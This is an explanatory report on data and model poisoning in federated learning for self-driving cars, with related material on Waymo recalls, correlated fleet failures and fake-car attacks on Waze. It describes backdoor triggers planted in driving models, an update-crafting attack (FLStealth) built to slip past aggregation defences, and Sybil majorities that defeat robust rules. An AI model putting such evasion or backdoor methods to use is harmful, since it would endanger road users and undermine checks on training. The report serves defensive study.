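No carmaker appears to train a driving model aboard its customers' cars in regular production. The closest equivalent is a system the chip company NVIDIA uses for its own driving software. According to NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, the system had been in production for over a year and had produced a dozen models, including ones that recognise traffic lights and signs, find the car's path and predict where other road users will go. Most performed at least as well as locally trained models.

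But the participants in NVIDIA's system are two training systems in different countries, not cars. A talk listed by NVIDIA (2024) describes the data as Chinese and American. The system is meant to learn from both without moving raw recordings across borders, which privacy laws restrict. The two sites take turns training the model instead of having their updates averaged. An attacker would need to get into one of the sites or poison the recordings it collects, and the server would not have many other updates to compare with the false one.

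Training aboard cars is still a research subject. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes a project with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact that uses their development fleet. One aim is to work out how much computing power and storage future cars would need. It was due to finish in the first half of 2026, and Vinnova's *Federated Fleet Learning* page still listed it as ongoing in March. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, also funds *Continuous, Active Federated Learning for Data Streams*, a project on learning from live vehicle data without storing it permanently, which runs until May 2027. RISE, a Swedish research institute, is working with Zenseact and NVIDIA on *DART*, a 12-month project that trains across organisations.

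Other trials involve more limited tasks than driving. Toyota has explored federated learning for object detection, and Ford has explored it for predicting when a driver will use the turn signal. RISE describes a project that planned to process data aboard at least 20 vehicles, and eventually 50 heavy electric trucks, partly to detect anomalies.

Solooki, in *From Pilot to Production*, writes that most federated learning efforts in transport remain pilots and rarely reach production across a fleet. Solooki works for a company that sells the technology and so has little reason to understate its use. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases* names many drug companies and banks that use federated learning, but its entry on transport names no carmaker. Poisoned updates are therefore mainly a risk for fleets that developers may build later.

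### Limiting what one car can contribute

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates. Suppose five cars propose a change to the same weight. Four honest cars send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker sends 21. The mean is 5.0, far from any honest car's value. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03, close to the honest cars' average of 1.0.

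The trimmed mean treats each weight separately, while another rule, Krum, compares whole updates. With $n$ cars and an assumed $f$ attackers, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. In the example, with one assumed attacker, an update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the attacker's update scores 796. Because Krum discards what every other car learned, a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

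FLTrust requires the server to have a small dataset of its own that it trusts. The server trains on this data to get its own update $u_0$, and gives each car's update the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i\cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right).$$

FLTrust gives a weight of 1 to an update that points in the same direction as the server's update, $u_0$, and a weight of 0 to one that points away from it. It also rescales every update to the length of $u_0$, so an attacker gains nothing by sending very large values. Its weakness is its reliance on the trusted dataset, because if that dataset has no angled junctions, $u_0$ contains little information about how to drive at them.

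These rules limit an attacker's influence without removing it. If the attacker in the example had sent 1.1 instead of 21, the trimmed mean would still have been 1.03, and nothing would have looked extreme. The attacker can push the model in the same direction every round, although the honest cars' updates will counteract this as the model gets worse on their data. The rules can also discard useful updates from honest cars. A car that drives on snow all winter sends unusual updates, and a server that discards them loses the rare experience the developer most wanted.

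Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, compared 14 aggregation rules on a model that recognises traffic lights. Attackers controlled five of the 20 simulated cars. Plain averaging kept accuracy at 97.97% or higher against six of the seven poisoning attacks. In the seventh, the attackers planted a trigger and multiplied their updates, which cut accuracy from 99.74% to 51.30%. Against the same attack, the trimmed mean reached 99.44%, Krum 98.64% and FLTrust 98.18%. Krum did worse, at 84.31%, against an attack designed to exploit it.

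Two of the other rules reached only 51.20% with no attacker present, so an unsuitable defence can do as much harm as an attack. These figures are for overall accuracy, which can be high even when a model contains a backdoor.

Protecting privacy can interfere with these defences. Updates can reveal something about the recordings used to produce them, so some systems use multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that combine updates without exposing any single one. A server that sees only the total can't tell which car sent an outlier. Mia and Amini addressed this by running FLTrust inside the cryptographic protocol, but the model then took longer to train.

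### Honest majorities and fake cars

Krum and the trimmed mean both rely on most updates coming from uncompromised cars. If three of the five cars in the example are compromised and send 21, the trimmed mean rises to 14.3 and the median is 21, and the values alone don't show which group is compromised.

Colluding attackers can succeed with fewer than half the cars. Suppose two cars send 21 and three honest ones send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If the server trims one value from each end, one 21 remains and the average is 7.7. Krum, set to tolerate two attackers, compares each update only with its nearest neighbour. The two false updates are identical, so Krum selects one of them. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, or at least seven cars in total when two are attackers.

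A hostile majority can also occur by chance, because the server usually trains with a small sample of the fleet in each round. If 30% of a large fleet is hostile and the server picks ten cars at random, at least six will be hostile in about one round in 21.

A Sybil attack works because the server counts updates regardless of how many people are behind them. One person who can register 600 invented cars alongside 400 real ones has a majority. A carmaker could make this much harder by requiring every update to be signed with a cryptographic key built into a real car. But Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that in the related case of radio messages between cars, such credentials prove that a message came from an enrolled vehicle, but not that its content is true. And if a software flaw let someone take over thousands of genuine cars remotely, all of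 their false updates would have valid signatures.

An honest majority across the whole fleet isn't enough to protect the angled junction, because a large share of the examples from such junctions can still be bad. If 15 of the 20 cars that recorded them in a round belong to the group, a robust rule might reject all 20 updates as unusual or accept the group's version, and either way the model doesn't learn to give way there.

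### Four attackers among forty cars

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* tested these defences on a model that predicts a path from one camera image. The paper calls this trajectory prediction, but the path is the one the car carrying the camera took, so the task is close to behaviour cloning. The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries.

The researchers simulated 40 cars, four of them hostile, and trained for 30 rounds. In each round, the server picked ten cars at random. Every car had 60 new images each round, because a real car may have to delete old recordings to make room. On average, one of the ten cars was hostile, but the number could range from zero to four.

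The researchers' untargeted attack, FLStealth, begins by training an honest model with weights $\theta_H$, just as an ordinary car would. The hostile car then trains a second model, $\theta_B$, to make this quantity small:

$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's prediction error and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the second model's prediction error up, while the other term keeps its weights close to the honest model's. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers used $10^{-9}$ because the difference in weights is usually tiny compared with the error. The hostile car sends the second model, so a server that looks for unusual weights finds little.

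The Off-Track Attack plants a backdoor. Hostile cars added a red square to 30% of their images and shifted the last five of the recorded path's 17 points to the right. About 3% of all training images therefore carried the square.

The table gives the model's prediction error without an attack and under FLStealth. For a model trained under the Off-Track Attack, the last column shows how much the error rose when the test images contained the square.

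| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Rise with the red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 3.11 | 342 billion | 0.33 |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 2.19 billion | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.26 million | – |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 42.5 | 0.39 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 0.06 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.19 |

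The FLStealth attack got past the defences that compare updates with each other or with the server's own update. Only Loss Defence and LossFusion kept the error near its normal level. Loss Defence tests each car's model on images that the server holds and drops the four that perform worst. FLStealth can't easily avoid being caught by this test, because it is designed to make the model predict badly.

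LFR also uses the server's images, but it scores each car by how well the combined model performs without that car's update. Two hostile updates can partly cancel each other, so removing one makes the combined model worse. LFR then keeps both and removes four honest cars. LossFusion runs LFR and Loss Defence separately and keeps whichever model has the lower error.

No developer would release a model with an error in the billions. FLStealth can sabotage training, but the developer would probably only lose time and go back to an earlier version. Under Krum the error rises less, from 3.56 to 5.42, but a comparison with the previous model should still reveal it.

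The Off-Track Attack would be more dangerous on the road because, like other backdoors, it doesn't show up in tests on ordinary images. The researchers conclude that it evaded every defence and that getting through in a single round can be enough to put the trigger into every car's model.

The measured effect is small, though, partly because the attack bends only the end of the path. The square raised the average error by 2% to 13%. The error rose least with Multi-Krum, but the researchers found that the square still changed its predictions. They also edited a photograph of a road in Singapore to compare the scene with and without a person holding up the pattern on a computer screen. With the pattern in view, the model's path went right, the opposite of the intended direction, even though the model had been trained with LossFusion. This single example doesn't establish a success rate, and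 no car followed the path.

The simulation favoured the defences in two ways. The researchers gave them the number of hostile cars among the 40, which a real developer wouldn't know. They also divided the images among the cars at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A real car records one region, one season and one driver's habits, so honest cars' updates would differ much more. That would make an attacker's updates harder to detect and defences based on similarity more likely to reject honest cars. The effect on the backdoor is harder to predict, because a trigger learned from four cars' images might fade faster in a more varied fleet.

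### Controlling a car's acceleration

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a simulated car. Each of ten participants trained its model in a virtual copy of a stretch of the I-695 motorway in Baltimore, built from drone recordings of real traffic. The model received the distances, speeds and accelerations of its own car and the cars in front and behind. It set how hard to accelerate or brake and received a large penalty for a collision. The models learned by trial and error, so the attack consisted of false updates rather than bad human driving.

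Two of the ten participants were hostile. In the worst case, they knew everything about the system, including the other participants' updates. The researchers measured the share of more than 50,000 test scenarios that ended without a collision. With no attack, every aggregation rule reached 100%. Under eight kinds of attack the results were very different:

| Aggregation rule | Attacks with a 100% no-collision rate | Lowest no-collision rate |
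|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 of 8 | 8.43% |
| Trimmed mean | 4 of 8 | 7.05% |
| Krum | 3 of 8 | 1.69% |
| FLTrust | 3 of 8 | 8.35% |
| SecApp | 8 of 8 | 100% |

SecApp is the researchers' own defence. It first looks for updates that lie within a set distance of more than half of all the updates, and picks the one nearest the centre of this group, $\mu^S$. It then goes back to all the participants and averages every update $\mu^k$ that satisfies

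$$\lVert\mu^k - \mu_{t-1}\rVert \leq \lambda\,\lVert\mu^S - \mu_{t-1}\rVert,$$

where $\mu_{t-1}$ is the combined update from the previous round. In other words, no participant may depart from the last round's result by more than $\lambda$ times as much as the central update does.

SecApp's performance depends heavily on the choice of $\lambda$. Of the five values compared, only 10 prevented every collision under all eight attacks. At 1, SecApp was too strict and discarded honest updates, and the no-collision rate fell to 17.89% under one attack. At 100, it accepted too many false updates, and the rate was 22.54% under another attack. A developer would have to choose the value before knowing which attack was coming.

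SecApp kept its perfect record with 40% of the participants hostile, but its performance dropped sharply above 50%. Its mathematical guarantee also requires fewer than half to be hostile. The limit comes from SecApp's first step, which looks for a majority. If six of ten participants collude and send nearly identical updates, they become that majority.

The task was also much narrower than driving. The car only had to keep its place between two braking vehicles, without steering or recognising anything. The nearly all-or-nothing results suggest that the model either learned this one skill or didn't. A poisoned model that crashes in nine scenarios out of ten would fail any sensible test before release, so SecApp's success here is stronger evidence that it can protect the training process than that it can catch a rare, hidden fault.

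In *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ben Chaabene (2026) tested data poisoning on small physical model cars. One hostile participant who swapped labels in most rounds reduced the shared model's accuracy by 20%. A defence that combined checks in the cars, votes among them and a final check on the server identified over 90% of the false updates. But with only three participants, the attacker made up a third of the fleet.

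### Models that check messages between cars

Some research on "vehicular" federated learning is about detecting malicious radio messages, not training a driving model. Connected cars can broadcast their position, speed and braking to each other, and a network in each car can learn to recognise malicious broadcasts.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 vehicles that trained such a detector without a central server. Each vehicle sent its weights to its neighbours and averaged what it received. The attacker wanted the detector to accept malicious messages that reported one particular position. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10% of its data made the detector accept 94% of those messages. When the vehicles shared their models, poisoning ten vehicles barely raised the average acceptance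 rate above 20%, and the attacker had to poison 70 to reach 90%.

This dilution is an advantage of sharing, but Demir and colleagues let the attacker change only the training data. An attacker who sent exaggerated weights could overcome the dilution, since the vehicles used ordinary averaging.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who leaves every label correct. The attacker changes some values in harmless messages to extremes typical of malicious messages. A detector trained on these examples learns to treat such extremes as harmless. The defence looks for messages labelled harmless that resemble malicious ones, then relabels or removes them. It kept the attack's success low without reducing accuracy on ordinary messages.

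Sagduyu and colleagues also asked when attacking and defending are worth the cost. Let the attack succeed with probability $r_A$ if there is no defence and $r_D$ if there is one, and let $c_A$ and $c_D$ be the two sides' costs. An attack that costs more than $r_A$ never pays. If $c_A$ lies between $r_D$ and $r_A$, and the defence costs less than the $r_A - r_D$ it saves, neither side has a fixed best choice. In equilibrium, they attack and defend with probabilities

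$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D}, \qquad p_{\text{defend}} = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}.$$

With invented values of $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $c_D = 0.3$, the probabilities of an attack and of the defence being used are both one half. Halving the cost of the defence halves the probability of an attack. A lower-cost defence is worth using even against rarer attacks, so an attacker who attacked more often than this would always face it. This is difficult to apply to cars because the costs and the probability of success have to be on the same scale, and it's hard to place a crash on that scale.

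A poisoned message detector could affect how a car drives even if the driving model itself has not been poisoned. Medam notes that a false emergency-braking alert can reach the planning software within about 100 milliseconds and make the car brake.

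## How would one corrupted model affect a whole fleet?

All the cars in a fleet run the same model, so they share any fault it has learned. The well-documented cases of this kind of spread involve ordinary software faults, not poisoning.

Two other ways for a fault to spread are still conjecture. A faulty car might record its own bad driving, which could then help train the next version of the model, even after the attackers have stopped. Another developer's cars might also film the faulty car, and its mistakes could then enter that developer's training data.

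### The same mistake in every car

Cars that run the same software and receive similar sensor data tend to make the same mistake for the same reason, so their failures are correlated. Human drivers who make the same mistake usually have separate reasons, such as one looking at a phone and another being tired.

Suppose $N$ cars meet the same unusual situation, each has a probability $p$ of handling it badly, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. The average number of failures is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

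$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With 1,000 cars and a $p$ of 1%, ten cars fail on average. If the cars fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and more than 20 failures would be very unusual. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 32. If the correlation is 1, there is a 99% chance that no car fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to School Transportation News. A fault that each car met once in 100,000 miles would then occur 20 times a week across the fleet, or about three times a day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet at about 2,000 cars, so a single car would meet the fault only once in 700 days and its own record would look fine. NHTSA used similar reasoning after one school bus incident, concluding from the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents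 were likely.

If 2,000 human drivers covered the same distance and made independent errors at the same rate, they would also average about three errors a day, with ten or more on roughly one day in 1,300. The fleet's shared fault produces much the same pattern as long as the cars encounter its cause at different times.

If the fault instead appears only during a citywide power cut, which happens once in 700 days and causes every car to fail once, the average is still one failure per 100,000 miles. But the fleet drives for almost two years without a failure and then has 2,000 in one evening.

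Human errors aren't fully independent either, since ice or a broken traffic light affects everyone nearby, but people react in different ways. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have cars that all make the same mistake. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said in the statement announcing the recall that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

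The backdoor triggers that researchers have tested would make it hard for an attacker to cause a whole fleet to fail at once. A roadside object or a pair of overtaking cars affects only the cars nearby. A fault tied to a type of junction would appear wherever such junctions exist, but at a fairly steady rate rather than all at once.

### Faults that Waymo had to correct

The school-bus fault is probably the closest real parallel to a poisoned forecasting model. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features did not cause the fault until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while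 the bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known event on September 22. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the data. Still, the case is good evidence that a change in how a car forecasts other people's movements can make it drive dangerously in one rare situation while the rest of the software works as before.

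The repair may not have been enough. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus violations it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The review is not a finding of fault, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March.

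Construction zones on freeways caused a similar sequence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases of Waymo cars driving past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on two days in April 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the cars in June.

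Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred them from the state's freeways starting November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The resulting recall covered 4,488 cars. A second recall of the same size concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice.

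In other cases, Waymo has acted much faster or much more slowly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a single empty car that slowed but did not stop for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the fleet away from places where this might happen again. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers over two years. Waymo was already working on that problem when NHTSA began asking about it.

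| Fault | Cars recalled | First known event | Response across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | December 4, 2022 | Update complete on December 26, 2024, about two years later |
| School buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | Update complete after eight weeks; adequacy under review |
| Freeway construction | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | Update complete on June 29, after 11 weeks |
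| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Restrictions the same day; final remedy still in development on May 6 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 1, 2026 at the earliest | Freeway trips stopped in November; no final fix by November 30 |

The recall figures include cars that ran the software, whether or not they malfunctioned. Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars in the first four recalls had the defect, as expected when cars share software.

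Installing the update took 12 days for the school buses and 13 for the construction zones. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company was noticing the fault, finding its cause and testing a change. A poisoned model would probably lengthen that stage, because engineers would also have to find the training examples responsible.

A company can restrict its fleet quickly only if it knows what the cars should avoid, and even then the restrictions may not cover every case. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm in November 2026 left several Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets in the city, and that the company paused its service there. The earlier recall concerned higher-speed roads, so this may have been a different fault.

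### When many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars stood in traffic while they waited for an answer.

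A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 waiting cars are blocking the streets, even though each is behaving as its designers intended, and the newest will wait half an hour for an answer.

The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. That count is surprisingly high, at about half the number of cars in that month's school-bus recall, and may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may therefore require moving particular cars first, which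 is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

Waymo suspended rides shortly after 7 p.m. and had its fleet back on the road the next afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). The company also began a fleet-wide update to give the cars information about power cuts.

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that local police called it a "system failure". Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and put the local fleet at over 1,000 cars as of late 2024. The affected cars were running again by the next morning, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), but the cause was still under investigation. Because so many cars stopped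 together, the fault seems more likely to lie in something they share while running, such as a server connection, than in what their driving model had learned.

Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once for a reason outside the software. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on July 4, 2026.

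### Could a fault survive retraining?

There appears to be no published case of a driving fault passing from one version of a model to the next through the fleet's own recordings. But some of the conditions for this exist, since Tesla's robotaxis can send recordings for training and Tesla has used software to label clips. If a developer trained a new model on the robotaxis' own steering and braking, the new model would learn from the old one's driving.

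Let $x_t$ be the share of bad examples among the training examples of one situation, such as arriving at an angled junction, when the developer trains version $t$. For the next version, a fraction $m$ of these examples comes from cars that version $t$ was driving. The rest come from human drivers, who drive badly in a share $h$ of cases. The model drives badly $k$ times as often as its training examples did. Before training, people or software correct a fraction $c$ of the bad examples. The new share is

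$$x_{t+1} = (1-c)\,[\,m k x_t + (1-m)h\,].$$

If the attackers have stopped and everyone else drives properly, $h$ is zero. Each new version then multiplies the bad share by $r = (1-c)mk$. The fault dies out if $r$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, until the share is so large that the simple formula no longer applies. The table starts from a bad share of 10% and uses invented values:

| Training data for each new version | $r$ | After 1 version | After 3 | After 5 |
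|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half from the fleet, copied in proportion | 0.5 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| All from the fleet, copied in proportion | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% from the fleet, fault amplified by half | 1.2 | 12% | 17.3% | 24.9% |
| The same, with half the bad examples corrected | 0.6 | 6% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Fresh human driving makes $m$ smaller, so a developer that keeps collecting it will usually dilute an old fault. A group that keeps driving badly can prevent the fault from disappearing. If $r$ is below 1, the bad share settles at

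$$x^* = \frac{(1-c)(1-m)h}{1-r}.$$

If half the examples come from the fleet, there is no correction, $k$ is 1.5 and 10% of human drivers behave badly, it settles at 20%, which means the loop has doubled the group's influence.

$k$ is about 1 for a model that samples from its training data. It is zero for a model that always takes the most common action, as long as bad examples are in the minority. With that second kind of model, a loop would help only a group that already supplied most of the examples.

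Automatic labelling can pass a corrupted model's mistakes on to new training data. Suppose a detection model has learned to overlook cars with a ball on the roof, as in Zhang and colleagues' lidar experiment. If the developer uses that model to label new recordings, the labels will leave out such cars, however well the recorded people drove. A separate labelling system, or a person who checks the labels, could prevent this.

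In trajectory prediction, the recording provides a correction. If a model wrongly predicts that a neighboring car will cut in, the following seconds show what that car actually did, and this becomes the right answer in the next training set. The false prediction can still make the self-driving car brake, though, and a planner trained on that recording might copy the braking.

The way a developer selects clips may also work against the loop. Tesla's shadow mode, as The Drive described it, saves a clip when a human driver's action differs from the model's output. If the model had learned not to give way, careful drivers would trigger this rule, and the cars would collect examples of the correct manoeuvre. When the model itself is driving, as in a robotaxi, there is no human action to compare. The rule could then miss the model's mistakes, but it would also give the developer no reason to save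 them for training.

A corrupted model's faulty driving could spread to other developers' fleets, but that spread would be hard to sustain. Robotaxis drive long hours in a limited number of cities, so other companies' cars must often film them. Those recordings could influence models that forecast how other vehicles will move, but such models arguably should learn how robotaxis behave, including their faults. Another company's cars would copy the faults only if their system learned to drive from surrounding vehicles, as in Chen and Krähenbühl's research.

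Even then, the effect would be small while most traffic is human. Suppose each of two fleets supplies 1% of the other's training examples, and each model copies a behaviour in proportion to how often it appears in those examples. A fault that passes from one fleet to the other and back would return at one ten-thousandth of its original frequency. Either developer could also leave the other's cars out of its training data, since robotaxis are often easy to recognise.

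### Rapid spread against rapid repair

A uniform fleet has a great advantage over human drivers because its developer can correct every car in 12 days. A fault that causes 20 events a week and is fixed after eight weeks causes 160 events in total. If 2,000 human drivers had an equally bad habit, they would repeat the mistake more than 1,000 times a year. When a fault occurs steadily and visibly, the fleet can therefore cause fewer events than human drivers would, even if the repair takes months.

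This advantage is much weaker when a fault stays inactive until one event triggers it in many vehicles at once. The 2,000 failures in the power-cut example would all happen in one evening, before engineers had any case to learn from.

The update system delivers new faults to the cars as efficiently as it delivers repairs. The school-bus fault arrived in an ordinary release. An operator that releases a correction quickly limits further incidents but has less time to check whether the correction causes other problems. Releasing it in stages helps with this but leaves some cars unrepaired for longer.

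A developer could reduce the correlation by running one model in half of its cars and a different model in the other half. Suppose each model has an independent 1% chance of containing a particular fault. The chance that every car has it falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance that at least half do rises to about 2%. But the developer would have to test and repair two models. And if both learned from the same poisoned recordings, their faults wouldn't be independent.

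Repairing a poisoned model could also be harder than repairing the faults in Waymo's recalls. The company could program its software to stay stopped for a school bus, but a learned behavior may have no single rule that an engineer can change. Returning to an earlier model works only if that model is not poisoned too. In the meantime, an operator that knew its cars failed to give way at angled junctions could route them elsewhere, as Waymo did with flooded roads. If the operator didn't know what triggered the fault, it couldn't route cars around it and might have to stop using the model in every car.

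## Has anyone manipulated driving data in practice?

Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone poisoning the training data of a self-driving car in use on the road. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who reviewed autonomous vehicle testing in 2024, knew of no such incident from the media or earlier research. As of December 2026, none appears to have come to light since.

They also grade attacks on a four-level scale by how close each has come to real traffic. At level II, the attack has fooled a model at a task cars perform, such as reading traffic signs. At level III, it has worked on a test vehicle, and at level IV it has affected a car on the road. All but one of the poisoning attacks they list are at level II. The exception made a small test vehicle detect its lane incorrectly.

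There also appears to have been no organised call for people to drive badly near particular cars to spoil their data, although one could easily circulate in a private chat. The nearest published suggestions are about confusing a car while it is driving. Phoenix New Times, for example, listed driving aggressively around self-driving cars as a way to confuse them, along with altering road signs and repainting lane markings.

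People have organised to poison other kinds of AI. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages, where programs that collect training data for language models will find it. The project's stated aim, on its website, is to damage machine intelligence. According to an anonymous insider, some of its members work for large US AI companies. This is good evidence that some people want to sabotage AI through its training data, but hiding a link on a web page is much easier and safer than repeatedly driving into a junction without giving way.

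### Why a successful attack might stay hidden

A backdoor could be in use today without anyone knowing, since ordinary tests don't reveal it. Bad driving by contributors would be hard to recognise as an attack even if the developer noticed its effects. A grader who rejects a clip of someone failing to give way will probably assume the driver was careless. If a model did learn to fail to give way, engineers would treat it like any other fault and add better examples, and they could fix it without learning that somebody had caused it deliberately. A company that did find out would have little reason to tell the public.

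Crash investigators are unlikely to fill this gap. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that investigators often need the manufacturer's help to get data out of a car and special software to interpret it, and that some of the information is proprietary. Even a complete record from the car would not show which training examples had taught the model to act as it did.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against manipulation by pranksters and protesters, who usually want an audience. A group that believed it had taught Teslas to ignore a junction would probably have posted a video by now. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee would keep quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that neither has tried.

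### Fake cars on Waze

The closest real cases involve traffic maps. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates traffic speed from the positions that its users' phones report. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, made Waze report a traffic jam that didn't exist.

Ben Sinai and colleagues ran many copies of the Waze app on a computer and gave them false positions, so that each copy looked like a moving car. They tested this on the Technion's closed campus to avoid affecting real drivers. When the fake cars stood still, Waze reported no traffic jam. It also reported none when they slowed gradually to 2 km/h, apparently because slow driving was normal on campus roads. The researchers then had the cars drive at 70 km/h for 20 minutes before slowing down, and Waze showed a jam and changed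 its recommended route. They needed only 15 fake cars, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the cars had stopped driving.

In their slides, the researchers joke that they "taught" Waze that people could drive at 70 km/h inside the Technion. The experiment is the nearest known equivalent of poisoning in a working road service because the first batch of false data changed what Waze treated as normal, which changed how it processed the second batch. The researchers had to infer this from the app's behaviour, since Waze had never published its method.

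Press reports made the attack sound much bigger. Ghermezian, in *Israeli Students Hack GPS App Waze to Create Fake Traffic Jam*, wrote of thousands of fake users, and Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"* said that the jam lasted for hours. According to Hayadan, a Waze vice president told the researchers that the company was looking into ways to prevent such attacks. Ben Sinai and colleagues notified Waze two months before they published and saw a change to the registration process about six months after publication. Six months after that, the attack appeared to be blocked, at least on the small scale they had tried.

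### Outvoting real drivers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, worked out how many fake cars, or "ghost riders", an attacker would need to create a fake traffic jam when real cars were present. On an empty road, one slow ghost rider was enough, and this held on 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia.

With several cars on the road, Waze didn't simply average their speeds. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast fake cars past the same point and found that this formula predicted the displayed speed:

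$$S = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}\,S_{\text{maj}} + n_{\text{min}}\,S_{\text{avg}}}{n_{\text{maj}} + n_{\text{min}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the larger group's speed, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average speed of all the cars.

If two real cars pass at 65 mph and three fake ones at 10 mph, the average is 32 mph, but the formula gives 19. With three real cars and two fake ones, the average is 43 mph and the formula gives 56. On a road with a 65 mph limit, Waze showed a jam below about 40 mph, so one extra real or fake car determines whether a jam appears. A driving model that learns the most common action has a similar threshold.

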